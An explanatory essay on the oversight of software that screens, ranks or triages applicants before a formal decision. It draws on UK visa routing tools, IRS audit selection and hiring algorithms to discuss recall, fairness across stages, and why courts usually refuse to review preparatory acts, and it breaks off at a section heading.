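# Oversight of AI that screens, ranks or triages people before a formal decision

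## Screening, ranking and triage before a formal decision

Public bodies and employers often receive more applications than their staff can read carefully, and many now use software to sort them first. A program may filter out some applications, rank the rest, flag files for an official to check, or send easy ones down a faster route. Somebody then takes the formal decision, the act that settles a person's legal position or application, such as a benefit award, a visa refusal or a job offer. An upstream step is any automated filtering, scoring, ranking, routing or summarising before this decision.

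The distinction matters because most legal protection applies to the formal decision. Someone who is refused can often ask for reasons, appeal, or go to court, but people placed at the bottom of a ranked list may have no refusal to appeal and may never learn that they were ranked.

### One application, from arrival to outcome

The British visitor visa system has one of the fullest public records of screening before a formal decision. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), who monitors the immigration work of the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has reported on it several times. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) describes the process in six steps. The applicant fills in an online form and pays the fee. The applicant then visits a local centre to give biometric data and hand over supporting documents.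 The centre sends the documents, or scans of them, to a decision-making office. A clerk there enters the application, and a program called the streaming tool classifies it by risk. An entry clearance officer decides whether to issue or refuse the visa. The applicant then receives either a visa in the passport or a refusal notice.

The software acts at the fourth step, before the formal decision at the fifth. The streaming tool used a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions, to assign each application a colour. Green meant low risk, amber meant medium risk or evenly balanced evidence, and red meant that refusal looked more likely. The colour determined how much time an officer had for the application. Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 green visitor applications a day, or 35 amber ones, or 25 red ones. On a seven-hour day, that is under six minutes for a green file and about seventeen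 for a red one. Amber and red files also called for what the Home Office terms enrichment, which means verifying documents, checking whether the applicant had complied with the terms of earlier trips, telephoning employers and interviewing sponsors.

This is triage, which means sending cases down different routes, such as fast approval, ordinary handling or close scrutiny. Software can act before the decision in other ways too:

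- Screening divides a pool into cases that go forward and cases that do not.
- Ranking orders a pool so that staff see the cases near the top first, or see only those.
- Risk selection picks the files that an official will check, using a predicted chance of error or fraud.
- Summarising condenses a file, so that the official reads a short version in place of the whole.

Summarising, which looks the most harmless of these steps, has caused a long dispute in Canada. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinook, a tool that the Canadian immigration department has used since 2018 to turn complex visa files into simplified views. Immigration lawyers and advocates objected that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and sent out generic refusals. The department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, is not AI, and makes no decisions. That reply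 does not fully answer the complaint, because an officer who reads only the summary bases the decision on what the summary includes. The department also runs a separate system that triages visitor applications by risk, so a single file can pass through more than one step before the formal decision.

The types also run into each other. A ranking turns into a screen as soon as the reader stops partway down the list.

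### Three example systems

An employer uses System A to rank a thousand job applicants by predicted suitability, and a recruiter opens the top 50 applications. A hiring manager then makes the formal decision, which is either to offer someone the job or to reject someone the employer actually considered. The other 950 applicants never receive a formal decision. They may get an automatic email or no reply. The tool does not need a pass mark to exclude them, and the recruiter forms no view of them. They are screened-out cases, meaning cases that an upstream step removed or ranked too low for anyone to examine.

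System B, used by a benefits office, estimates the chance of error or fraud in each claim and flags 5% of claims for a manual check. If 20,000 claims arrive in a month, officials check 1,000 of them. A benefits official makes the formal decision to award, refuse, reduce or withdraw the benefit. Nearly every claimant eventually receives that decision, but nobody receives a decision about the flag. A claimant whose check finds no problem receives an ordinary award letter, perhaps late, and a claimant who cannot find the required papers and gives up may receive no decision at all.

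System C belongs to a visa office and is modelled on the British streaming tool. It rates each application green, amber or red, and the rating determines how closely an officer examines the application. The formal decision is whether to grant or refuse the visa. An officer makes that decision whatever the rating, unless the applicant withdraws. Applicants receive no decision about the rating itself.

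In January and February 2017 Croydon issued visas to 96% of green visitor applications, 81% of amber ones and 49% of red ones. These totals don't show how far the tool predicted well and how far officers followed the colour. The Croydon and Istanbul inspection gives some evidence that officers followed it, because managers appeared to fall back on the rating to defend decisions that inspectors disputed. Going against the colour also took more effort. According to ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, which examined the closure of overseas visa offices, an officer needed a manager's approval to issue a visa on a red file, or to refuse a green file on which there had been no extra checks and no adverse information. Still, officers approved about half of the red visitor files, and among applications to settle in the UK Croydon approved a larger share of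 the reds (72%) than of the ambers (62.5%). The colour clearly did not determine the decision by itself, but it did affect how much time officers spent, what checks were made and what paperwork officers needed to disagree with it.

The Home Office withdrew the streaming tool in 2020. Its successor, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), sorts visitor applications into "complex" and "non-complex" and sends the complex ones to more senior officers, who have lower daily targets.

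### Removal, scrutiny and delay

These systems can hurt people in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

System A harms people by removing them from the pool, which ends their chance of having anyone consider their application on its merits. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) examines the same problem in grant-making, where proposals that fail the first screening do not re-enter the process, however good they are. If the screen keeps a weak proposal, a committee spends some time reading it and can still turn it down, but nobody is in a position to correct the rejection of a good one. The paper therefore treats recall, the proportion of relevant proposals that the screen keeps, as the main test of an early filter. An employer running System A could not calculate its recall without opening some of the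 950 files.

A person selected for scrutiny stays in the pool but faces more questions, more documents to find, an interview and an official who starts from suspicion. This is the typical harm of System B, and System C can cause it as well. The burden can fall on a great many people for the sake of a few, even if an honest claimant loses little by a check and the office has to check somebody. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes a CARS profile that marked as complex every applicant of one nationality who met two other broad criteria. The Home Office justified it on the ground that around 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa, which means that about 94% had not. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on government AI, count increased scrutiny by police or enforcement bodies as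 an adverse consequence, alongside the refusal of a loan and the loss of benefits.

Officials do not always look more closely at applications labelled complex. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, carried out in 2025, reports on 29,402 sponsored student applications that CARS had routed as complex. Officials made no additional checks and held no interview in 43% of them. Applicants withdrew 7% of the 29,402, but the figures do not show how many did so because of the process.

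Delay is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the person does get a decision in the end. Neal looked at the visitor applications the Home Office received worldwide on 1 November 2022. Of those that CARS had routed as complex, 48% took longer than the published standard of 15 working days, compared with 7.5% of non-complex applications. The slowest group was applications that began as non-complex but that a junior officer then passed upwards, and 66% of these missed the standard. Neal accepts that some of this delay is unavoidable because harder cases take longer, and the office was also short of trained staff. But everyone had paid the same standard fee, and the Home Office's equality assessments had predicted minimal impact on service.

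Das and colleagues compared the Canadian government's published impact assessment of its visa triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit, and concluded that the assessment did not adequately capture waiting and uncertainty as harms. People who post about their visas are probably not typical applicants, so the study is better evidence of what delay does to people than of how many it affects. If a visa arrives after the wedding an applicant planned to attend, the delay has had the same effect as screening them out.

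### What changes when software does the sorting

People were screening applications before computers did. Recruiters have always skimmed CVs and put most aside. Before files from some countries reached Croydon, local staff sifted them for forgeries and suspicious content. When the Home Office suspended the streaming tool in August 2020, clerks took over the routing by hand with four questions. They asked whether the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries; whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income; whether the applicant or a sponsor had been in work for two years; and whether the stay would last less than a month. Three or more yes answers made the application non-complex. Human sifters do not necessarily read carefully. A clerk who entered applications into CARS told Neal's inspectors, "We are not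 reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words".

Automation changes the scale of screening. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the Home Office received 4.23 million visitor applications, and CARS routed 896,185 of them (21%) as complex. ICIBI heard that the tool was using more than 200 risk profiles for visitors alone.

Automation also makes the sorting uniform, where two clerks would disagree. But a mistake in a shared rule affects everyone's sorting, while a clerk's mistake affects only that clerk's cases. When someone temporarily deleted a single question from the streaming tool, some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber. A senior Home Office manager defended uniformity, telling ICIBI that local knowledge can embed poor practice and produce inconsistent results, whereas a tool applies the same evidence everywhere and leaves something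 to audit. Some officers, however, said their colleagues relied too heavily on the tool and were losing the skill of judging risk for themselves. A written rule is easier to inspect than a habit, but this is an advantage only if someone outside the office has the power to inspect it.

As a result, an automated step may leave no trace that the applicant can see, whereas someone rejected by a recruiter could at least suppose that the recruiter had glanced at the CV. Published descriptions can also be wrong, so even an applicant who studies them may misunderstand the system. Neal found that CARS was automatically treating one age group as non-complex, although age was not mentioned in the published policy, and was counting seven years of past travel instead of the published five.

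### The protections, and why they wait for a decision

Due process is the duty of a public authority to treat people fairly when it decides about their rights or interests. The authority must usually give the person notice of what it proposes or has decided, give reasons, let the person respond at a hearing or in writing, and have an impartial official decide. Landau and colleagues call notice an essential prerequisite for any challenge, and they cite *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that the opportunity to be heard must suit the person's capacities and circumstances. Private employers generally owe no such duty, so applicants in System A must rely on employment, discrimination and data protection law.

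In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, meaning within its powers, by a fair procedure, and not irrationally. The court can cancel an unlawful decision and tell the body to decide again, but it does not normally decide the application itself.

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge an outcome, or the step that produced it, and to obtain a remedy. Philosophers sometimes use the word more narrowly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define it as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They separate this from recourse, which is advice about the next attempt. A rejected applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview has recourse, but no grounds for saying the rejection was wrong. The broader definition suits upstream steps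 better, because information is of little use if nobody has the authority to reopen the case. People still need information before they can challenge anything. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that a candidate who is told only that an opaque system rejected them has nothing to challenge. Many of the 950 in System A would not even be told that a system had rejected them.

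An audit right is a legal power to inspect a system's data, rules and results across many cases, whoever holds it. It serves a different purpose from contestability. Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error, while a model's developers and users have to show that it is reliable, which takes expertise that ordinary people lack. An auditor with all 1,000 applications might discover that System A ranks women lower than equally qualified men, which no single applicant could see from one rejection. But the audit would not by itself get any of those women an interview.

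Apart from the audit right, these protections developed around the formal decision because it changes someone's position. It also has a date, an author and usually a text, so the person has something to appeal and the court has something to cancel. Courts have usually declined to hear separate challenges to preparatory acts, the administrative steps that lead up to a decision, partly because a good final decision can correct an earlier mistake. Even people who receive a formal decision may have few protections. ICIBI noted that people refused a visitor visa could not use administrative review, the Home Office's internal procedure for correcting caseworking errors.

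The arrangement depends on somebody eventually looking at the whole case. Nobody does so for the 950 applicants in System A, and in Systems B and C the official who looks has already received a flag or a colour. Binns and Veale (2021) raised this problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* for Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU rule on solely automated decisions. Reviewing their article for Jotwell in 2022, Mireille Hildebrandt thought the rule's focus on the last decision in a chain was perhaps the most significant problem they identified. This leaves open which of these protections can apply to the upstream step.

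## How an early filter limits every later choice

The protections that come with a formal decision can help only the people whose cases reach that stage.

Narrowing occurs when one stage of a process reduces the set of cases from which the next stage can choose, and the removed cases do not come back. Call a case suitable if a careful reviewer with the whole file would approve it. Stage one's recall is, as before, the share of suitable cases that it keeps. Stage two's is the share of the suitable cases reaching it that it approves. Multiplying the two gives the share of all suitable cases that succeed:

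final recall = recall of stage one × recall of stage two

Later stages can approve only the suitable cases that stage one passes on, so final recall cannot exceed stage one's recall. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) derives the same relationship for hiring, where a qualified person's chance of getting the job equals their chance of an interview times their chance of an offer after one.

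### The recall ceiling

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable, 50 under the age of 40 and 50 over it. A screen passes 45 of the suitable younger applicants and 25 of the suitable older ones. Its recall is 90% for the younger group, 50% for the older group and 70% overall. An unbiased reviewer who makes no mistakes then reads every remaining file and approves all 70 suitable people. A reviewer who recognises nine in ten suitable people would approve 63. Better reviewing can therefore add at most seven suitable people, because the reviewer never sees the 30 that the screen rejected.

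The perfect reviewer sees 45 suitable younger people and 25 suitable older ones. An inspector who examined only the reviewer's work would find no fault and might well conclude that fewer suitable older people had applied.

How well the reviewer can repair the imbalance depends on the number of jobs. With 40 jobs, the reviewer can choose 20 people from each group. With 100 jobs, only 25 older people can get one, and hiring equal numbers would mean turning away 20 suitable younger people without benefiting anyone. In both cases, the 30 people whom the screen removed get no job.

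Real processes often have more than two stages. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes seven, from the arrival of a vacancy to the handover of a shortlist. Along the way, an analyst chooses keywords, a platform searches and filters profiles, and the analyst makes a final selection. If four such steps each kept 90% of the suitable people remaining, about 66% of the original group would reach the employer.

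The first cut also tends to use the least information. In the model in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019), an organisation observes a few features of every candidate, discards some candidates, and learns more only about those who remain. Recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people, work similarly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that the second stage can be more accurate and less biased because it handles fewer items, but warns that the first can pass it an "irrecoverably unfair" set.

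### Fair stages and fair outcomes

Bower and colleagues show when an organisation can get a fair process by making each stage fair separately. If the interview and hiring stages each pass qualified minority candidates at some multiple of the majority's rate, the multiple for the whole process is the product of the two. In the example above, the screen passes suitable older people at only 25/45 of the younger rate. To cancel this, the reviewer would have to approve the older people who pass the screen at 1.8 times the rate of the younger ones.

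In one illustration, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. If minority applicants are interviewed at three times the majority's rate, 15 majority and 5 minority applicants get interviews. Hiring from both groups at the same rate then gives an expected 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority hires. Tripling the minority's rate at the hiring stage instead gives the same expected hires. But if minority applicants are helped only at the interview stage, and majority interviewees are then hired at three times the minority's rate, the benefit of that help disappears.

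The result depends on the interview stage being fair to people who could do the job, which is different from being fair to people with good CVs. Someone may have the skills but never have had guidance on writing a CV. The process as a whole can therefore be unfair even if the screen treats good CVs from both groups alike and the manager treats all interviewees alike.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, examined the popular remedy of shortlisting equal numbers of men and women even when more men apply. To fill the women's half, the screen has to accept lower scores from women. If the hiring manager uses the same criteria as the screen, the extra women score lower again and are not hired. In their model, equal shortlisting has no effect on who gets hired when the screen's and manager's scores agree perfectly, and produces equal hiring when the scores are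 unrelated. Simulations with nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms also showed limited gains where the two sets of scores were closely aligned. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a screen designed to find candidates whom managers tend to overlook but would still find competitive. The hires were simulated, so the proposal still needs a trial with actual managers.

*Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) proves that when tests measure one group's skill less reliably than another's, an employer that gives both groups the same number of tests and applies the same rule cannot get the same outcomes for both. Requiring fairness at every stage can also make the final selection worse than requiring it only at the end. According to the 2019 multistage result summarised in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit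 Variance* (2020), this loss in quality has an upper limit and is smaller when the organisation learns the sensitive feature, such as gender, later in the process.

### Narrowing by scrutiny

Risk selection removes nobody from the process, but it narrows what officials can find, because they find errors only in the files they open.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 benefit claimants each contain 500 incorrect claims. A tool flags 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, at random within each. Officials check the flagged files and find 100 errors among 2,000 files in the first group and 25 among 500 in the second. All of these findings are right, but the office corrects people in the first group four times as often. It also checks 1,900 people with correct claims in that group, against 475 in the second. Appeals would not reveal this difference, because everyone with a finding to appeal made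 a real error. A manager who compared the totals might even decide that the first group deserved the extra checks. Comparing errors per check would show that the rate is 5% in both groups.

Real tools do not flag at random, and a group that makes more errors will attract more checks under any sensible system. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) could test whether differences in errors explained racial differences in audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and tested the estimates against voter records in which people had stated their race. They also had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show how much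 people underreport, including those the IRS would not normally have picked.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to working people on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit accounted for only about a fifth of the overall gap in the main breakdown. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. The gap remained when Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

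To find the cause, they simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants.

| Basis for choosing whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

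The direction of the gap depends on what the tool looks for. Mistakes about which children a person may claim lead to large credit overclaims, and they were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from unreported business income, and the people hiding most of it were disproportionately not Black. This explanation is partly an inference, since the IRS keeps its method confidential. The inference is well supported because official documents describe the main selection program as a search for ineligible credit claims, and the simulation built on that aim comes close to the actual rates.

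The IRS has reasons for its choice of whom to audit. Auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, against $23 for other claimants, so switching to the more expensive audits might force it to do fewer. But whom to audit is a policy choice about which errors matter, and a taxpayer cannot reopen that choice by appealing against an audit finding.

### When many offices share one filter

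When several employers use the same screen, a suitable person can be more likely to be rejected by all of them. Suppose such a person applies to five employers, and each employer's screen has a 50% chance of rejecting them. If the screens err independently, the chance that all five reject the person is about 3% (0.5⁵). If all five employers use the same screen and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 50%.

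When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. It can lead to outcome homogenization, in which a person tends to get the same result from each of them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this effect in about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The vendor built different models for different jobs, but it stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. More applicants were recommended for none of the jobs they applied for than would be expected if each job's screening were independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, the pattern of rejections was close to what independent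 decisions would produce.

Total rejection was still uncommon. Of the 522 applicants who tried ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) got no recommendation. About 84% of applicants used the system only once. When the vendor ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each person. But people apply for only some jobs, and for the kinds that similar applicants chose, a person would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%. If the screens were independent, ten would be enough. The data contain no measure of how good the applicants were, so some of these rejections may have been correct.

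Pooled figures also hid differences between jobs. Across the whole dataset, the models recommended Black applicants at about 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the usual US test for adverse impact (a ratio of at least four-fifths). But about 11% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

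Buying from different vendors may not stop employers from screening out the same applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten language models from ten developers to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, excluded 5.6% of applicants, while versions further trained to follow instructions excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase came from growing agreement about skills and qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But the further-trained models also excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, a gap that is harder to defend because the researchers had varied only names and graduation dates between otherwise identical profiles. The profiles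 were much shorter than real CVs and the models were fairly small open ones, so the percentages are not forecasts for the labour market.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If employers fill a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. With three candidates and two jobs, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out whether the employers use a single random ranking or two independent ones. The five-employer calculation does not account for this because it holds each employer's pass mark fixed, which implies more jobs when the screens differ. They also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who does not get the job.

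This is a strong reply for hiring, and it shows that nothing about unemployment can be inferred from the jump from 3% to 50%. It does not apply to most benefits and visas, because an office that can approve everyone who qualifies has no fixed number of places. When a shared filter wrongly stops one person there, nobody else gains. Even in hiring, the argument addresses how many people lose out, but not whether they are the right ones. Hedden and Raghavan accept that using different algorithms has an advantage here, since they make different mistakes and can together pick better candidates than any one of them. They add that a single algorithm combining many could do as well, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. They also note that discrimination may be easier to detect in one shared tool.

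### Keeping matters off the agenda

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related argument, that power has two faces. People exercise the first when they win an open contest over a decision, and the second when they confine the agenda to safe questions, so that a troublesome matter never comes up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz later called this second face nondecision-making, and complained that researchers who studied only decisions would miss it.

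They were writing about public controversies, so the comparison with job applications and benefit claims is loose. But their idea does fit the case of the inspector who examines the perfect reviewer's 70 approvals and finds nothing wrong. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the idea confused covert control with a more general bias in how institutions work, and that it gave little help to empirical research. The second objection is weaker for a screen, because someone with access can read its rules and a sample of the files it rejected. The first still matters, because the tax study found a large racial gap in a system that had no data on anyone's race, and nothing in the study suggests that an official wanted the gap.

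### When a filter does little harm

One objection is that every process must filter. An employer with 1,000 applicants and ten interview slots will reject most of them without an interview, whether or not it uses software. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews, describes how recruiters conventionally draw up a shortlist from the application and a keyword-match score. They follow no fixed rule and adjust the list's length to the slots available. Human filters do not necessarily leave better evidence, either. At the Barcelona agency, the analyst made the final selection without a formal protocol and left no record of why anyone was included or excluded.

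The objection is right that limiting later choices is not enough reason to reject a tool. The useful comparison is between the tool and the filter it replaces, and some filters do much less damage than others.

High recall is the simplest safeguard. Suppose the employer in the first example lowers the pass mark so that the screen sends on 500 files instead of 200. It now keeps 95 of the 100 suitable people instead of 70. At five minutes a file, finding those 25 extra people takes 25 more hours of reading, which may be too much for a temporary post but very little for a permanent one. However, overall recall can be high even when recall for a small group is low. If only ten of the 100 suitable people belong to the group and the screen rejects five of them, overall recall can still be 95%.

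A second route to consideration also increases the number of suitable people available to later stages, if it does not repeat the first filter's mistakes. In the original example, the screen missed 5 suitable younger people and 25 older ones. If recruiters searched the rejected files by a different method and found 40% of those missed, they would recover 2 younger and 10 older people, bringing the totals available to 47 and 35. A search using the same criteria as the screen would recover hardly anyone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers some evidence from actual recruiting. Recruiters who chose among an AI system's recommendations produced a more gender-balanced selection than the recommendations alone, with fairness scores of 0.791 to 0.813 compared with at most 0.699. The fairest sets of candidates came from searches recruiters ran themselves after seeing the recommendations.

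A triage system most needs to let officials move a case to another route before the applicant loses anything by being on the wrong one. The British visa system allowed such moves, but most of the applications that officers moved up were late. Tax audits can also be harder to undo than they look. The IRS usually freezes a refund during a check and releases it if the claim is sound. But Elzayn and colleagues note that a claimant who fails to answer the IRS's letter typically loses the credit.

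## Why courts usually wait for the final decision

A reviewable decision is an act that a court will examine on its own. A preparatory act, such as a flag or a colour rating, usually does not qualify. Legal systems word this rule differently, and some versions could allow a court to review a step that comes before the final decision.

### The tests in four legal systems

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main statute on how federal agencies work, lets people challenge "final" agency action. The Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) set two conditions for finality. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative or intermediate step does not count. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. According to Hickman (2023), this is still the framework.

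In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service had written an opinion that an irrigation project threatened two species of fish, but a different agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, had to decide how to run the project. The Court still treated the opinion as final, because the Bureau could lawfully harm the fish only if it followed the opinion's conditions. An advisory document can therefore be reviewable if it legally constrains whoever acts next.

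In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), by contrast, the Supreme Court made Standard Oil wait for review. The Federal Trade Commission had opened a case within the agency by issuing a complaint against the company, after finding "reason to believe" that it had broken the law. The company said the Commission had no such reason. The Court declined to examine that claim yet because the complaint settled nothing and the company's only burden was having to respond.

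In the European Union, IBM challenged the European Commission's statement of objections in a competition case before the final decision. In *IBM v Commission* (Case 60/81, 1981), the Court of Justice held that a measure can be challenged if it has binding legal effects and distinctly changes the applicant's legal position. In a procedure with several stages, this is normally the final measure, which settles the institution's position. The Court made an exception for an earlier act that itself completes a separate, special procedure. It added that a person who challenges the final act can rely on defects in the steps that led to it.

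The Dutch General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht, or Awb) generally requires people to wait for the final decision before they object or appeal. Article 1:3 defines a *besluit*, the kind of decision people can challenge, as a written decision by an administrative authority that is a legal act under public law. Article 6:3 rules out objections and appeals against a decision about how to prepare a *besluit*, unless that decision directly affects someone's interests apart from the *besluit*.

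Australian law gives more weight to practical effect. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), Chief Justice Mason held that a reviewable decision generally has to resolve the issue, at least in a practical sense. An intermediate finding does not normally qualify unless the statute provides for it.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the further question of whether a computer-generated letter is a decision at all. A tax officer had entered details into a template system, which produced a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum, including interest, would clear a debt. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office then asked for more interest. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision to waive that interest. In their view, a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process and that conclusion to be expressed outwardly, and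 the officer had never concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to technology that can decide without human thought.

Two American doctrines go further than postponing review, one by presuming against it and the other by limiting the rights of people under investigation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, because it depends on priorities and resources that the agency understands better. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the Court allowed the US Commission on Civil Rights to withhold complainants' names from officials accused of voting discrimination, and to deny those officials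 the chance to cross-examine witnesses. Due process did not require the safeguards of a trial because the Commission only found facts and could not punish anyone or issue orders.

### The argument for waiting

The case for making people wait has three premises:

1. A preparatory act changes nobody's legal position.
2. If the act is flawed, the person can raise the flaw against the formal decision.
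3. Earlier review would stall administration.

If all three are true, courts lose little by waiting. The argument works well for IBM or Standard Oil, which knew about the step they disliked, expected a decision and could pay lawyers to fight it. Few people in Systems A, B and C are in that position.

### Whether the step changes a legal position

System C's colour does not itself grant or refuse a visa. British officers needed a manager's approval to issue a visa on a red file, so an applicant might still invoke *Bennett*. But that requirement was an internal working rule, and an officer who ignored the colour could presumably still have issued a valid visa. The fish opinion in *Bennett*, by contrast, limited what the Bureau could lawfully do.

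The premise fits System B even better. In *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra* (2025), a letter to parliament, the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) reasons that choosing to check someone has no legal effects by itself. The GDPR uses a wider notion of decision, so this reasoning does not settle the question for data protection law. For administrative law, the reasoning is hard to fault, even though a check can take up much of a claimant's time and cause considerable worry.

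Suppose a government department runs System A, since administrative law seldom applies to private employers. None of the thousand applicants had a right to the job, so the department can argue that the 950 whose files nobody opened lost nothing the law protects. But the rules on public appointments may have given them a right to be considered, and if so, the ranking deprived them of it. Their position also looks settled in the practical sense used in *Bond*, because nothing further will happen to their applications.

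*Pintarich* makes their case harder. If a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion, a court could find that nobody decided anything about these applicants, because no recruiter formed a view of them. That would be odd, since the applicants who received the least attention would have the weakest claim to review. Their best argument is probably that a person chose to open only 50 files, and that this choice ruled out the other 950. Some Australian statutes avoid part of this problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own, but a position on a list may not count as a decision under those statutes either.

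### Whether people can raise the flaw later

The APA expressly allows a court reviewing a final action to review the intermediate steps behind it. This could help a System C applicant who is refused, learns that the file was red and can show that the officer relied on the colour.

People often have difficulty finding out that AI was used before the formal decision. In a study of automated risk selection, Dutch public service bodies told researchers that their decisions did not mention its use, according to the interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The study was too limited to generalize to every Dutch agency, but a claimant who receives such a decision has no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

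Other people have no suitable decision to challenge. They include the 950 in System A, System B claimants who give up during a check, and those who pass the check and have only an award letter.

Engstrom and Ho (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* why even the cases of people whom an agency selects and then sanctions are unlikely to bring an enforcement algorithm before an American court. A person who did nothing wrong will argue that in court and can win without anyone examining the algorithm. Under *Standard Oil*, the cost of defending the case is not a legal injury either, so the person gets no separate remedy for being improperly selected. If the person did break the rules, a court can dismiss the improper selection as harmless error, meaning a mistake that did not affect the result.

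The earlier example of two groups of benefit claimants shows what this leaves uncorrected. If the office had flagged the first group at the same rate as the second, it would have found about 25 errors there instead of 100. Although each sanction is correct, about 75 people face one because of the uneven flagging.

Cancelling those sanctions would let people keep money they were not entitled to. The harmless error rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether a particular claimant should repay, but it does not resolve whether the office may keep selecting people this way. A discrimination claim might also fail. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant in an American criminal case who alleges selective prosecution must show a discriminatory purpose. The tax audits described earlier would be very hard to challenge under a similar standard, because the IRS held no data on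 race.

People who suffer delay face a similar obstacle. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a predictive model called QDD to find disability claims it will probably grant and fast-track them. Claimants on the fast track have no reason to sue. Claimants the model passes over who later lose will argue about their disability, because that decides their benefit. Engstrom and Ho think the model is most likely to have misclassified the claimants it passes over who eventually win. These claimants might be allowed to sue over the delay, but they receive back pay, so a court applying the *Mathews v. Eldridge* balancing test for how much procedure due process requires may not think they have much at stake.

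*Webb v. Colvin* (2013) involved a comparable mistake. An SSA judge had misread the agency's manual and refused to consider a claim for expedited processing. The court rejected the complaint because the mistake had not affected the decision on benefits.

### Whether early review would stall the work

The British Home Office routed nearly 900,000 visitor visa applicants as complex between January 2024 and June 2025. If one in a hundred had gone to court over the routing, there would have been nearly 9,000 cases, and many of those applicants would probably have received a visa decision before the hearing.

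Courts have given other reasons for waiting. In *Bond*, Mason warned that a looser test would fragment decision-making. In *IBM*, the Court of Justice did not want to rule on questions before the Commission had taken a position on them. Early challenges might also force an agency to reveal how it selects cases, which could help people avoid selection.

These are good reasons for courts not to hear a case about every flag, but much weaker reasons to refuse a single case about the model that produced the flags. In System A, the 950 also have no pending decision for a court to interrupt. A court could delay only someone else's appointment, which is a real but smaller disruption.

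### Challenging the tool as a rule

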